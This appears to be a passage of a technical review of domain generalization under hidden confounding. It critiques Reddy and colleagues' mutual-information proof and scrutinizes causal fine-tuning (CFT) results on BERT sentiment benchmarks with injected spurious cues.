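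Many other models fit the same data. Half the cases have x = 1, and 90% of those have y = 1. For the other half, we can't tell from the data what y would have been if x had been 1. The probability of y = 1 under do(x = 1) can therefore be anything from 45% to 95%. In real text, any particular paragraph makes up a tiny share of the data, so the range runs from nearly 0% to nearly 100% and is close to useless.

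Extra training domains can help show which model is more plausible, but they don't determine the size of the hidden influence. If x and y agreed in 90% of cases in one domain and 80% in another, the first model would need a different causal effect in each domain, which makes the second more plausible. Now suppose "Does the job" is positive 87% of the time in one domain and 81% in another. This fits the shoppers above if the easy-going ones write 95% of these reviews in the first domain and 85% in the second. It also fits shoppers who are always positive or always negative, if the positive ones write 87% and 81%. If both kinds of shopper are equally common overall, the interventional prediction is 60% in the first case and 50% in the second.

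The direction of causation also matters. If the label causes the text, as with star ratings, changing the text from outside has no effect on the label, so the interventional prediction is the overall share of positive labels. In the running example, this is 50% for every review, even though the sentiment words stay 80% accurate in all three domains. A stable predictor can therefore be much more useful than the interventional one.

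### Fine-tuning and weight averaging

To compare the method families, let C and D be the two domains just described, where "Does the job" is positive 87% and 81% of the time respectively, and suppose it appears equally often in both. The next table shows what a model trained with each objective would predict if "Does the job" were the only text.

| Method | Predicted probability of a positive label | Loss at deployment |
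|---|---|---|
| ERM on C and D | 84% | 1.24 |
| Averaging the log-odds of a model from C and one from D | 84% | 1.24 |
| DRO over the two domains | 81% | 1.14 |
| V-REx with a very strong penalty | 50% | 0.69 |
| Interventional prediction | 60% | 0.77 |

ERM relies on the mix of shoppers who write a given text being the same at deployment as in training. More data, a frozen encoder or stochastic weight averaging would not change its target of 84%. WiSE-FT could change the prediction if the zero-shot model had been trained on text from a different mix of shoppers, but the change might not be large enough.

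These methods can still work in two situations. In the first, easy-going shoppers write more than a third of these reviews, so the predicted label remains the better guess. In the second, the text reveals the hidden variable. Suppose a longer review contains clues that are 1,000 times as likely from an easy-going shopper as from a demanding one, on every platform. Given the earlier 9-to-1 ratio, the shopper is almost certainly easy-going in training, and is still 99.1% likely to be easy-going at deployment, where the ratio is reversed. If the two types otherwise behave as before, the share of positive reviews falls only from 90.0% to 89.5%. This may be one reason standard fine-tuning does well on long, informative texts.

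### IRM and V-REx

IRM assumes that some useful representation gives the same label distribution in every domain. "Does the job" doesn't meet this condition on its own, because the best prediction of a positive label is 87% in C and 81% in D. IRM could use the sentence only by grouping it with others whose positive share is higher in D than in C, so that the differences cancel out. As with the tag and punctuation, that coincidence might not hold in a third domain.

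A confounder can also make IRM reject features that are stable given the label. In the running example, sentiment words match the label 80% of the time. If a hidden difference between shoppers makes 50% of reviews positive in one domain and 70% in another, then among reviews with positive words, 80% are positive in the first domain and 90% in the second. The words now violate IRM's condition, although people use them in the same way in both domains. Giving positive and negative reviews equal total weight within each domain would fix this, and is possible because the labels are available in training.

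IRM still works if the confounder affects only features that the encoder can separate from the rest, the share of positive labels stays fixed, and there are enough domains to expose every shifting feature. The running example meets all of these conditions.

V-REx assumes that a good predictor can have the same loss in every domain. If a text is positive 87% of the time in one domain and 81% in another, only a prediction of 50% gives equal losses, so a strong penalty pushes the prediction towards that uninformative value. Here, this happens to give the lowest deployment loss in the table. With many texts, the average losses can also be equal across domains while individual predictions remain wrong. V-REx is more promising when the hidden variable does not change how difficult the task is and the stable features alone can equalise the losses.

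### DRO and reweighting

DRO over domains assumes that deployment is a mixture of the training domains. In any mixture of C and D, easy-going shoppers write between 85% and 95% of these reviews, but at deployment they write 10%. The method therefore predicts 81%, the correct value for the worse of the two domains. Group DRO has the same problem when its groups are based on a visible cue, because the hidden mix can change inside each group. If the company had recorded the type of shopper and used it as the domain, DRO would predict 50% and have a loss of 0.69 whatever the mix.

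A ball around the training data doesn't require the deployment data to be a mixture, but it does require a measure of distance. Among reviews with this text, the change from 84% to 36% positive is a χ² distance of 0.86. A ball of radius 0.43 already includes an even split of labels, so any ball large enough to cover deployment leads to a prediction of 50%, as in the running example.

A better set would include only changes that the confounder can produce. Defining it requires a distance between distributions of the confounder, but nobody has measured the confounder or knows how many values it has. In the shopper example, the confounder's shift from 90% to 10% has a χ² distance of 3.6, much larger than the distance between the two label distributions. Only someone who knew the hidden shares could calculate that number. DRO remains a reasonable choice when there are grounds for assuming a limit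 on the hidden shift, or when the recorded groups capture most of it.

JTT and similar methods assume that a first model's errors mark the examples that will become common at deployment. Here the errors are the 16% of reviews that are negative. Demanding shoppers wrote 44% of these, compared with 10% of all reviews, so the errors carry some information about the hidden type. Dissatisfied easy-going shoppers wrote the rest. Repeating the errors 3.5 times in training would give the interventional prediction of 60%, and repeating them 9.3 times would give the correct deployment value of 36%, but there is no basis in the training data for choosing either number of repetitions.

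### Alignment and augmentation

DANN trains features so that they don't reveal the domain, which assumes that good features are equally common in every domain. In the example where 50% of one domain's reviews and 70% of the other's are positive, positive words appear in 50% and 62% of reviews. DANN would have to distort this feature to make the domains indistinguishable. Class-conditional alignment would keep it, because the words match the label equally often in both domains. But class-conditional alignment fails if the hidden variable also affects how people express the same opinion. If demanding shoppers use fewer enthusiastic words in their positive reviews, the distribution of words in positive reviews changes with the share of demanding shoppers.

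Augmentation relies on edits that change what the confounder did to the text but leave the evidence for the label intact. Ilse and colleagues give the example of a country that influences both which animals appear in photographs and how the landscape looks. Changing all the features of the landscape would break its link with the animal, but they concede that one usually cannot check whether an edit covers all these features. Switching the platform tag might be enough. But "Does the job" contains no separate cue to switch, because the same three words carry the evidence about both the product and the shopper. A paraphrase such as "It works" is likely to have the same problem.

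### The case for domain-specific relations

Reddy and colleagues go further, arguing that under hidden confounding a model should learn how inputs relate to labels in each domain as well as what all domains have in common. This would explain why ERM often matches specialised methods, since ERM can use information about the domain.

In a synthetic regression, an outcome Y depends on an input X and a hidden U whose average differs between domains. Within each domain, Y rises with X. But in the pooled data, domains with higher values of X have lower values of Y, so a regression on X alone fits a falling line. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Adding summary statistics of X for each domain, such as its mean, standard deviation and quantiles, recovered the rising line.

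They support the argument with a decomposition of mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much one variable reveals about another and is zero if the two are independent. I(A; B | C) is the same measure with C known. For a representation φ, a label Y, a domain E and a prediction Ŷ, their Proposition 4.1 is

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − ½ I(φ; E | Y) + ½ I(Y; E) + ½ I(φ; E) − ½ I(Y; E | φ) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

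| Term | Reddy and colleagues' name | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| I(φ; Y \| E) | Conditional informativeness | What the representation reveals about the label within a domain |
| I(φ; E \| Y) | Variation | How far the representation differs between domains for the same label |
| I(Y; E) | Label shift | How far the label shares differ between domains |
| I(φ; E) | Feature shift | How far the representation differs between domains overall |
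| I(Y; E \| φ) | Concept shift | How far the label differs between domains for the same representation |
| I(φ; Y \| Ŷ) | Residual | What the representation reveals about the label beyond the prediction |

Reddy and colleagues then say that DANN reduces feature shift, and they connect IRM with reducing variation. The link between IRM and variation is doubtful, because IRM's constraint requires the same representation to have the same label distribution across domains, which means zero concept shift. In the example with 50% and 70% positive reviews, the sentiment words have no variation but still violate this constraint.

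Proposition 4.2 is the central step. If a hidden variable influences both X and Y, and causation between X and Y runs in only one direction, the four middle terms supposedly cancel out:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The remaining advice is to maximise what the representation reveals within each domain and to make the prediction use all of it.

### A gap in the proof

The proof rests on two inequalities for each causal direction. When X causes Y, they are

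I(φ; E | Y) ≥ I(φ; E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ)

When Y causes X, both are reversed. Reddy and colleagues justify them by looking at which paths in the causal graph open or close when one conditions on a variable.

The chain rule of mutual information puts a strict limit on such pairs. What φ and Y together reveal about E is the same whichever comes first:

I(φ; E) + I(Y; E | φ) = I(Y; E) + I(φ; E | Y)

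Rearranging gives

I(φ; E | Y) − I(φ; E) = I(Y; E | φ) − I(Y; E)

The first inequality makes the left side zero or positive, and the second makes the right side zero or negative. Both can hold only if both sides are zero. The reversed pair gives the same result. The two-term formula therefore describes a special case in which all four inequalities are equalities, and hidden confounding alone does not produce that case.

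A counterexample shows how far off the formula can be. A hidden variable has one value in domain A and another in domain B, and the two domains contain equal numbers of reviews. The hidden variable makes some feature appear in 60% of A's reviews and 40% of B's. A review is positive in A exactly when the feature is present, and in B exactly when it is absent. X causes Y, and the hidden variable influences both, as the proposition requires.

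Within either domain, the feature determines the label and carries 0.97 bits of information about it. In the pooled data it carries none, because 60% of reviews are positive with or without the feature. A classifier that uses only the feature therefore has I(Y; Ŷ) = 0 and a residual of zero, but the formula gives 0.97. The second inequality also fails, because label shift is zero and concept shift is 0.97 bits.

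This example refutes the formula but supports the informal argument, because a model that knows the domain can predict perfectly here, while one that doesn't can learn nothing from the feature. Path arguments of this kind are enough to determine when variables are independent, but not which of two dependences is larger when several paths remain open.

Using mutual information as the goal has a second problem, because a classifier that is always wrong gets the maximum score. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. In the running example, the ERM classifier is wrong 90% of the time at deployment, but its predicted labels carry 0.53 bits. The labels from the words-only classifier, which is right 80% of the time, carry only 0.28 bits.

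Their evidence that real datasets contain hidden confounding has a related problem. They estimated four kinds of shift on eight tabular datasets and found all of them significantly above zero. On seven of the eight, estimated concept shift was between 1.88 and 2.13. These values are impossible because a yes-or-no label, such as whether a household receives food stamps, contains at most 1 bit. The estimates also violate the chain rule, which requires variation minus feature shift to equal concept shift minus label shift. For food stamps, the first difference is 0.126 − 0.108 = 0.018 and the second is 2.118 − 0.030 = 2.088.

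The likely cause is the estimator, which may be heavily biased on this mixture of continuous and discrete columns. Testing whether an average over random subsets differs from zero cannot reveal this bias. Even with accurate estimates, the four shifts could occur together for other reasons, such as a change in the rules that determine the label.

The paper appeared at ICLR 2026 under the same title. Reddy and colleagues revised the abstract but kept the claim that generalisation requires domain-specific relations. The conference slides, *When Shifts Happen* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues), contain the same paired inequalities and present the two-term formula as a theorem. In a companion paper, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (2026), Reddy, Verma and colleagues try to explain why boosting does well on tabular data with hidden confounding shifts. The conference slides for that paper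 reuse the formula.

### Scores on tabular data

The experiments compare three specialised methods with two versions of ERM: XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary small neural network. The table shows average accuracy from the preprint. The untuned scores are averages over five random settings per method. For the tuned scores, Reddy and colleagues tried 100 settings for each method on each dataset and chose among them by accuracy on in-distribution validation data.

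| Method | Untuned, in-distribution | Untuned, out-of-distribution | Tuned, in-distribution | Tuned, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM (XGBoost) | 85.2% | 77.0% | – | – |
| ERM (MLP) | 83.6% | 73.3% | 83.7% | 80.9% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% | 82.5% | 79.6% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 65.5% |
| V-REx | 59.7% | 63.1% | – | – |

The tuned and untuned columns are not directly comparable, because the tuned ones cover only five datasets. For the untuned ones, the paper mentions six datasets in one place and eight in another. The slides repeat both sets of scores. *Paper Note*, a third-party summary, gives different out-of-distribution figures for the published version, 72.9% for XGBoost and 62.8% for IRM, so the preprint's numbers may not be final. XGBoost scores higher than IRM in both versions.

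ERM scores highest in every column, but the scores are little evidence of why. After tuning, group DRO trails the MLP by 1.2 points in-distribution and 1.3 points out-of-distribution, so the shift hardly affects the gap. XGBoost's lead over the other methods may be due more to decision trees suiting tabular data than to confounding.

IRM's tuned results look like failed training. On the diabetes data, its in-distribution accuracy averaged 42.5% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 36.5 points. This is what would result if about 87% of people in the data did not have diabetes, two runs predicted "no" for everyone and three predicted "yes" for everyone. The out-of-distribution mean of 43.5% and standard deviation of 31.9 points fit the same pattern if about 83% did not have diabetes. On three other datasets, IRM's accuracy was identical across runs, which would also happen if the model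 predicted the same label for every input. An excessive penalty could cause this, because a score of zero for every input reduces the IRMv1 penalty to zero. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that invariance itself harms accuracy.

Reddy and colleagues also varied which columns the models could use. When the models had columns with a plausible but uncertain causal link to the label as well as those with a well-established one, out-of-distribution accuracy rose by 1.8 to 6.9 points for all five methods. Adding every remaining column then raised the scores of XGBoost and IRM but slightly lowered those of the MLP, group DRO and V-REx. These results support using more than the clearly causal columns, but they give less support to the abstract's broader claim that using all available columns improves generalisation.

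### One predictor or several

The search for one stable predictor usually starts from an invariance assumption. In *Unsupervised domain adaptation under hidden confounding* (2024), this assumption is that the target, given its direct causes, has the same distribution in every domain, whatever happens to the other variables. If one of those causes is hidden, conditioning on the observed ones is no longer enough to guarantee this.

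*Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless defends using a single predictor. It defines a stronger form of invariance that allows generalisation under hidden confounding even when the data do not identify the causal function, so a predictor can be stable without being the true causal effect. The paper models distribution shifts with systems of simultaneous equations from econometrics, and reports better generalisation than ERM on synthetic and real data. However, the result depends on a structural model of the shift, which is hard to justify for the features of a text encoder.

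Part of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what changes between domains. Yu and colleagues keep the overall distribution of the hidden variable fixed and let its effect on the text vary. Reddy and colleagues let the distribution shift. If the share of easy-going shoppers in the whole population fell from 50% to 20%, the interventional prediction for "Does the job" would drop from 60% to 42%. The prediction would therefore differ between domains, and a classifier that kept using 60% would reflect the old population.

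A domain-specific predictor can achieve a lower loss. For "Does the job", predicting the correct deployment value of 36% gives a loss of 0.65, compared with 0.77 for the interventional prediction. But the model needs information about what kind of domain it is in. In Reddy and colleagues' regression, the summary statistics of X provided this information. Computing such statistics for a new platform would require a batch of its reviews, which brings the method close to adaptation. Mixture-of-experts models, with one expert for each value of the confounder, need some other information to choose between experts, and the version that Prashant and colleagues propose assumes that training covers every value that occurs at deployment.

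Without any information about the new domain, the choice of prediction depends on how large a shift one expects and how much weight one gives the worst case. Across all possible mixes of shoppers, the highest loss is 1.34 for the training prediction of 84%, 0.79 for the interventional prediction and 0.69 for a plain 50%. In domains close to training, the training prediction has the lowest loss and the plain 50% has the highest. *Unsupervised domain adaptation under hidden confounding* describes a setting in its own method that involves the same trade-off. At low values of this setting, the model absorbs some of the hidden confounding, which improves its predictions in domains that resemble the training data.

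## Causal fine-tuning: a test against black-box baselines

Texts and labels alone do not determine the interventional prediction, so a method that aims for it needs further assumptions. Causal fine-tuning (CFT), which Yu and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, takes these assumptions from a causal graph. It works with a single training domain and needs no labels for domains or cues. Yu and colleagues claim that CFT "outperforms black-box domain generalization baselines", based on tests with BERT on reviews into which they had inserted cues.

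### Why aim for do(x)

An earlier version, *Attuned to Change* by Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), explains the choice of target. An ideal classifier would use the deployment value of p(u | x), the mix of writers behind each text. This is unknown, so one option is DRO over distributions close to the one in training. Yu and colleagues reject DRO because there is no basis for measuring closeness when u is hidden, and because worst-case training is needlessly cautious when the shift is small.

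They propose instead to treat the text as uninformative about the hidden variable by default, using p(u) in place of p(u | x). This is the maximum-entropy choice, which assumes as little as possible beyond the overall distribution of u. The result is the interventional prediction, which was 60% for the review "Does the job". They expect this default to help mainly when the shift is drastic.

The default works only if p(u) stays the same. The paper assumes it does, but a conference poster for an earlier version, *Causal Fine-Tuning of Pre-Trained Language Models for Robust Test Time Adaptation* by Yu, Zhou and colleagues, describes the problem with p(u) changing arbitrarily.

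### The assumptions

CFT represents each text by three vectors:

- R₀ is the sentence vector from the original, frozen BERT.
- R₁ is the sentence vector from a copy of BERT fine-tuned on the labelled reviews.
- Φ (phi) holds low-level features, which in practice come from the word vectors at BERT's input.

The causal graph has hidden variables behind these vectors. C is the stable part of the text's meaning and the only one of these variables through which the text affects the label. It influences both R₀ and R₁. S₀ and S₁ are spurious, and S₀ influences only R₀ while S₁ influences only R₁. Φ influences C. One hidden confounder influences both Φ and the label, and another links Φ with the sentence vectors.

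Four assumptions do most of the work:

- A change of domain affects only S₁.
- Φ influences the label only through C.
- No hidden variable influences both Φ and C, or both C and the label, apart from the confounder that acts through Φ.
- C can be computed exactly from R₀ and R₁.

The last one relies on a theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) about pairs of views, such as two differently altered copies of a photograph. The content the views share can be recovered if they differ in style and the process that produced them is invertible. CFT treats the frozen and the fine-tuned BERT as two such views of a review, so it can work with one domain because pretraining takes the place of a second.

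Yu and colleagues use the graph to guide the design of the training objective, but they do not claim that BERT literally contains C and Φ. They rely on experiments to show whether the result is robust.

### The adjustment formula

Under these assumptions, they prove that

p(y | do(x)) = Σ p(y | Φ′, c) · p(Φ′), summed over all values Φ′

where c is the value of C computed from the text x. The formula keeps the text's own c, pairs it with the low-level features of every other text in turn, and averages the predictions. (They write p(Φ′) as an average over texts x′, which comes to the same thing.)

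The proof has three steps:

1. R₀, R₁ and Φ stand in for the text, so do(x) means setting all three.
2. Setting R₀ and R₁ determines c. Nothing else about the text influences the label directly, so p(y | do(x)) equals p(y | do(c)).
3. C and the label are also correlated for a non-causal reason, because a hidden variable influences the label and, through Φ, also influences C. Comparing only texts with the same Φ removes this correlation. Averaging over the overall distribution of Φ then gives p(y | do(c)). Statisticians call this back-door adjustment.

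The second step uses do more loosely than usual. In the graph, C causes R₀ and R₁, and setting an effect does not change its cause, just as holding a thermometer's reading at 30 degrees does not warm the room. The formula is easier to defend as p(y | do(c)), the label distribution if C were set to the value that the text indicates.

### How training and prediction work

The practical method has five parts:

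1. Make two copies of BERT. Freeze one and fine-tune the other with cross-entropy, as in ERM.
2. Run each review through both copies. A small network turns each sentence vector into a version of C with 192 numbers, a quarter of the length of BERT's vector. The loss is the squared distance between the two versions minus their entropies. The entropy terms stop the network from giving every review the same C.
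3. Split the review's word vectors into ten equal stretches, average within each stretch, average the ten results and pass them through another small network. The output is Φ.
4. Train a head, a small network that predicts the label from C and Φ.
5. To classify a review, keep its C but replace its Φ with that of another review in the same batch. Do this 20 times and average the predictions.

The frozen copy is no longer needed after training, so the final model is about the size of an ordinary fine-tuned one.

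The ten stretches in part 3 make no difference if they are equal in size, because the average of equal-sized averages is the overall average. Φ is therefore close to a bag of words and contains hardly any information about word order.

Part 5 makes each prediction depend on the other reviews in the batch. If reviews arrive one at a time, the head would have to use the review's own Φ, since no others are available. Storing Φ vectors from the training set would solve this. The formula permits it because the assumptions make the distribution of Φ the same in every domain.

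### A head that may learn to ignore Φ

In the formula, p(y | Φ, c) is the label distribution among texts that have both this Φ and this c. To learn it, a head must be trained on pairs in which C and Φ come from the same review. The swapping should happen only at prediction.

Algorithm 1, the printed training procedure, instead shuffles Φ within each batch and then trains the head on C, the shuffled Φ and the label. Except when a review happens to keep its own Φ, the shuffled Φ carries no information about the label. The best head under this procedure therefore predicts from C alone, which makes the averaging at prediction pointless.

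How much this matters depends on whether C contains the cue. In the running example, Φ is the platform tag, and C contains either the sentiment words alone or both the words and the tag. The table shows the results for a review with positive words and a "Yelp" tag. The third row assumes the head splits the tag's weight equally between C and Φ, as gradient descent would tend to do with two identical copies of a feature.

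| C contains | Head trained on | Predicted probability of "positive" | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Matched pairs | 69% | 80% |
| Words | Shuffled pairs | 80% | 80% |
| Words and tag | Matched pairs | 61% | 80% |
| Words and tag | Shuffled pairs | 41% | 10% |

If C is clean, both heads rely on the words, and the one that does not use Φ has slightly lower loss (0.50 against 0.53). If the tag has leaked into C, matched training can assign part of the tag's influence to Φ, and averaging then removes that part. Shuffled training leaves all of the influence in C.

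The reported scores give some indication of which head Yu and colleagues trained. In their second test, CFT scored 97.5 on the training data, while a variant that uses each review's own Φ scored 91.4. If both had the same kind of head, giving CFT the wrong Φ should have made it fit the training data worse, so its higher score suggests shuffled training. However, predictions varied less between runs with 5 or 20 draws of Φ than with one, which could not happen if the head ignored Φ completely. Pseudocode often leaves out details, but the code released with the paper would show which head was trained.

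### Two injected cues

Both benchmarks use Amazon and Yelp reviews labelled positive or negative. The first follows the stop-word design of Veitch and colleagues. It adds a suffix of repeated x's or y's to the words "the" and "and", so "the" becomes something like "thexxxx". In training, 90% of negative reviews get the x suffix and 90% of positive reviews get the y suffix. Yu and colleagues ran this test separately on Amazon and Yelp, using only reviews where these words occur early.

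The second benchmark uses the inserted strings "amazon.xxx" and "yelp.yyy" to imitate a link between platform and sentiment. Both benchmarks have five test sets, in which the cue agrees with the label in 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10% of reviews.

All methods start from the base version of BERT, with 5,000 training reviews and 2,000 test reviews per class. A fifth of the training reviews serve as a validation set for choosing the best checkpoint. This approach, called training-domain validation, uses no test data but favours models that rely on the cue. Each run makes ten passes over the training data, and reported scores are averages over five runs with different training samples.

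The description of the platform benchmark is unclear on an important point, which is how the inserted string relates to sentiment. The printed rule ties the string to the platform, so a review from Amazon gets "amazon.xxx" 90% of the time. This links the string to sentiment only if platform and sentiment are themselves linked. A note in the rule equates Yelp with label 1, which means "positive" in the first benchmark, but the paper's opening figure pairs Yelp with negative reviews in training. The worked example is a negative Yelp review with "yelp.xxx" inserted, which is not one of the two strings in the rule.

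If every Yelp review in the data had one label and every Amazon review the other, a classifier could separate the classes by topic, since restaurant and product reviews use different words. Topic would then be a second cue, perfectly reliable in all five test sets. BERT should learn that difference easily, so the low scores below make this reading less likely. The scores closely fit the simpler reading that the string agrees with the sentiment label at the stated rates.

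### Results on the platform cue

The table gives F1 scores as the platform string becomes less reliable. The last two columns are calculated from the scores at 90% and 10% by treating F1 as accuracy, which is reasonable when the classes are balanced.

| Method | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | When cue is right | When cue misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer on frozen BERT | 87.8 | 69.6 | 51.5 | 33.4 | 15.3 | 97% | 6% |
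| Standard fine-tuning (ERM) | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 | 98% | 31% |
| SWA | 91.3 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 47.4 | 97% | 42% |
| WiSE-FT | 91.3 | 76.6 | 61.8 | 47.0 | 31.8 | 99% | 24% |
| CFT | 90.6 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 49.2 | 96% | 44% |

If a is the accuracy on reviews where the cue is right and m is the accuracy where it misleads, the score is 0.9a + 0.1m at 90% agreement and 0.1a + 0.9m at 10%. For CFT, solving these two equations gives a = 96% and m = 44%. The predicted score at 50% agreement is then 69.9, and the reported score is 70.1. For every method in the table, the predictions for the three middle columns are within 0.3 points of the reported scores, so the five test sets amount to two measurements.

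CFT has the highest score at 50% agreement and below. Its lead over standard fine-tuning reaches 11.4 points at 10% agreement, but it scores 0.8 points lower when the cue is as reliable as in training. On reviews where the cue misleads, its accuracy is 44%, which is below chance, so it still follows the cue more often than the review's sentiment. CFT moderately reduces reliance on the cue, and SWA reduces it nearly as much without a causal graph.

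Yu and colleagues suggest that WiSE-FT did badly because it is sensitive to its mixing weight, which they left at 0.5. BERT also lacks the zero-shot classifier that WiSE-FT is meant to start from.

### SWA wins the stop-word test

The order changes when the cue is a suffix on stop words.

| Method | Yelp, 90% | Yelp, 50% | Yelp, 10% | Amazon, 90% | Amazon, 50% | Amazon, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
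| Linear layer on frozen BERT | 86.4 | 56.8 | 26.9 | 87.9 | 52.8 | 17.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning (ERM) | 92.9 | 71.2 | 49.2 | 92.4 | 70.8 | 49.3 |
| SWA | 92.8 | 77.9 | 62.9 | 92.2 | 75.8 | 59.8 |
| WiSE-FT | 93.2 | 74.4 | 55.9 | 92.5 | 71.5 | 50.4 |
| CFT | 93.0 | 75.8 | 58.4 | 92.4 | 74.3 | 56.4 |

CFT again improves on standard fine-tuning, by 7 to 9 points at 10% agreement, but SWA scores another 3 to 5 points higher. The poster reports the same Yelp scores for CFT but compares them only with frozen BERT and standard fine-tuning, so CFT comes first there.

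Yu and colleagues reply that SWA is a general regulariser that improves most models, while CFT specifically addresses confounded shifts and should outperform SWA as the shift grows. To test this, they repeated the Amazon experiment with the injected noise scaled up four and eight times. The table shows CFT's lead over SWA in points.

| Cue strength | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
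| Original | +0.2 | −0.9 | −1.6 | −2.4 | −3.4 |
| Four times | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.3 |
| Eight times | +0.3 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

CFT leads in all ten comparisons with a stronger cue, but the leads are small and come without a measure of how much scores vary between runs. They also do not grow steadily. At eight times the original strength and 10% agreement, where CFT's advantage should be clearest in theory, both methods score 33.1 after rounding. Both have lost most of their robustness at that strength.

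### What the p-values separate

For the platform test, Yu and colleagues used paired t-tests across the five runs. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good on average, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant. "C alone" is a version of CFT whose head does not take Φ as input.

| CFT compared with | 90% agreement | 70% agreement | 50% agreement |
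|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | Below 0.05 (CFT worse) | 0.092 | Below 0.05 |
| SWA | Below 0.05 (CFT worse) | 0.969 | 0.624 |
| WiSE-FT | Below 0.05 (CFT worse) | Below 0.05 | Below 0.05 |
| C alone | 0.204 | 0.277 | 0.189 |

None of these tests shows CFT to be better than SWA, or the full method to be better than C alone. The accompanying text describes CFT as significantly better at both 70% and 50%, but at 70% the difference is significant against WiSE-FT and not against standard fine-tuning. Five runs can easily miss a real difference, so the high p-values do not prove that the methods are equally good.

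Yu and colleagues report no significance tests at 30% and 10% agreement because they considered the margins too large to need them. That is fair for standard fine-tuning, which trails by 8.3 and 11.4 points, but SWA trails by only 1.1 and 1.8 points. Those gaps could well be noise, since even SWA's 4.9-point lead over standard fine-tuning at 50% agreement had a p-value of 0.060.

### Which part of the method helps

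Several variants of CFT help to separate the contributions of its parts. The scores below come from the platform test.

| Variant | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CFT | 90.6 | 70.1 | 49.2 |
| C alone | 91.1 | 66.8 | 42.3 |
| C with the review's own Φ, no averaging | 90.0 | 52.7 | 15.1 |
| Φ alone | 89.8 | 51.2 | 12.6 |
| CFT with R₁ in place of R₀ | 91.2 | 64.4 | 37.2 |
| Standard fine-tuning, for reference | 91.4 | 64.8 | 37.8 |

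The identical-view ablation, in the second-last row, gives CFT two copies of the fine-tuned vector. This removes the comparison between frozen and fine-tuned BERT and leaves everything else unchanged. The scores drop to those of standard fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues had predicted this failure, saying that CFT reduces to standard fine-tuning if the two views don't differ in an informative way.

This is the paper's best evidence that the frozen copy matters. It also shows that swapping Φ does nothing by itself, since this variant still swaps Φ and gains nothing. But the ablation doesn't establish why the frozen copy helps. Under the theorem, it helps because comparing the views isolates a causal variable. A simpler explanation may be that C has to be predictable from the original BERT, which limits how far fine-tuning can reshape the features that the head uses. The paper has no control that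 simply penalises the fine-tuned vector for moving away from the frozen one, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

The theorem's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the cue's presence in both views. Both come from the same review, so both can encode the inserted string. The linear layer on frozen BERT got only 6% of reviews right when the cue was misleading, so R₀ encodes the string very clearly. R₁ encodes it too, or standard fine-tuning would not have failed. The two views therefore share the cue, and aligning them creates no pressure to exclude it from C. The drop in the score for C alone, from 91.1 to 42.3, is consistent with this.

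Under the assumed graph, a change of domain acts only on S₁, which influences only R₁. C and Φ should therefore each have the same relation to the label in every domain. A classifier that uses Φ alone should then score the same on all five test sets, but its score falls from 89.8 to 12.6.

Yu and colleagues attribute the poor result for C with the review's own Φ to a path in the graph that opens when a classifier uses both R₁ and Φ. But the head receives C and Φ, and if C were the true stable variable, that path would stay closed and this variant would also be stable. The simpler explanation is that Φ averages word vectors, and a repeated string like "amazon.xxx" is easy to detect in that average.

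They acknowledge that they deliberately injected cues that violate the graph, for instance by adding spurious paths absent from it. They see this as a strength, because nobody can say that they generated the data to suit their method. This does protect the experiment from circularity, but it also means that the identification theorem cannot explain the gains, because its conditions do not hold in the data where the gains appear.

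The theory and the algorithm also give Φ roles that are in tension. In the theory, Φ consists of low-level features that stay the same in every domain, and any features that change belong to S₁. Yu and colleagues leave the choice of a suitable Φ to the modeller. In the description of the algorithm, though, Φ is supposed to capture the cues that are sensitive to the shift, and the experiments support this second description.

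Yu and colleagues also tried taking Φ from different layers of BERT, with three runs each. At 10% agreement, CFT scored 49.4 with the input word vectors, 45.4 with the first layer, 48.1 with the fifth, 44.2 with the tenth and 46.8 with the last. Standard fine-tuning scored 38.0. They argue that lower layers work best because they carry more of the low-level signal, but the first layer did worse than the last. All five choices beat standard fine-tuning by at least 6 points, so the gain depends little on what Φ contains, as one would expect if the head made little use of Φ.

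### More data closes the gap

In the stop-word test, CFT's advantage over standard fine-tuning shrank as the training set grew, and it became insignificant at around 7,000 reviews per class. Someone with 5,000 reviews per class could therefore label about 4,000 more in total and do about as well with standard fine-tuning. Yu and colleagues add that a stronger cue might require more data.

In the running example, more data from the same domains could never help, because the tag was a better predictor than the words. In the benchmarks, however, the cue is right 90% of the time, and a model can probably judge the sentiment of a whole review more accurately than that. Suppose it judges sentiment correctly in 95% of reviews without the cue. The log-odds are then ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the sentiment judgment, compared with ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the cue. If the two are independent given the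 label, the ideal ERM solution follows the sentiment whenever they conflict, and its accuracy is 95% at every level of agreement.

On that assumption, BERT failed these tests because it had not learned the sentiment well enough. The cue is a simple string that a model can learn from a few examples, whereas sentiment can be expressed in many ways. With 5,000 reviews per class and a fifth set aside for validation, only about 800 training reviews contradict the cue, few enough for a large model to memorise. Anything that helps the model learn sentiment from limited data should then improve its robustness, which would explain SWA's strong results and might explain part of CFT's gain.

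This makes the benchmarks a test of how quickly fine-tuning learns an easy shortcut. That is a practical problem, but it differs from hidden confounding as in the "Does the job" example, where more data from the old platforms would not help. In the stop-word benchmark, the label directly determines the suffix and the review's words keep their meaning in every test set, so a stable predictor exists and ERM can in principle find it.

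### Baselines that are missing

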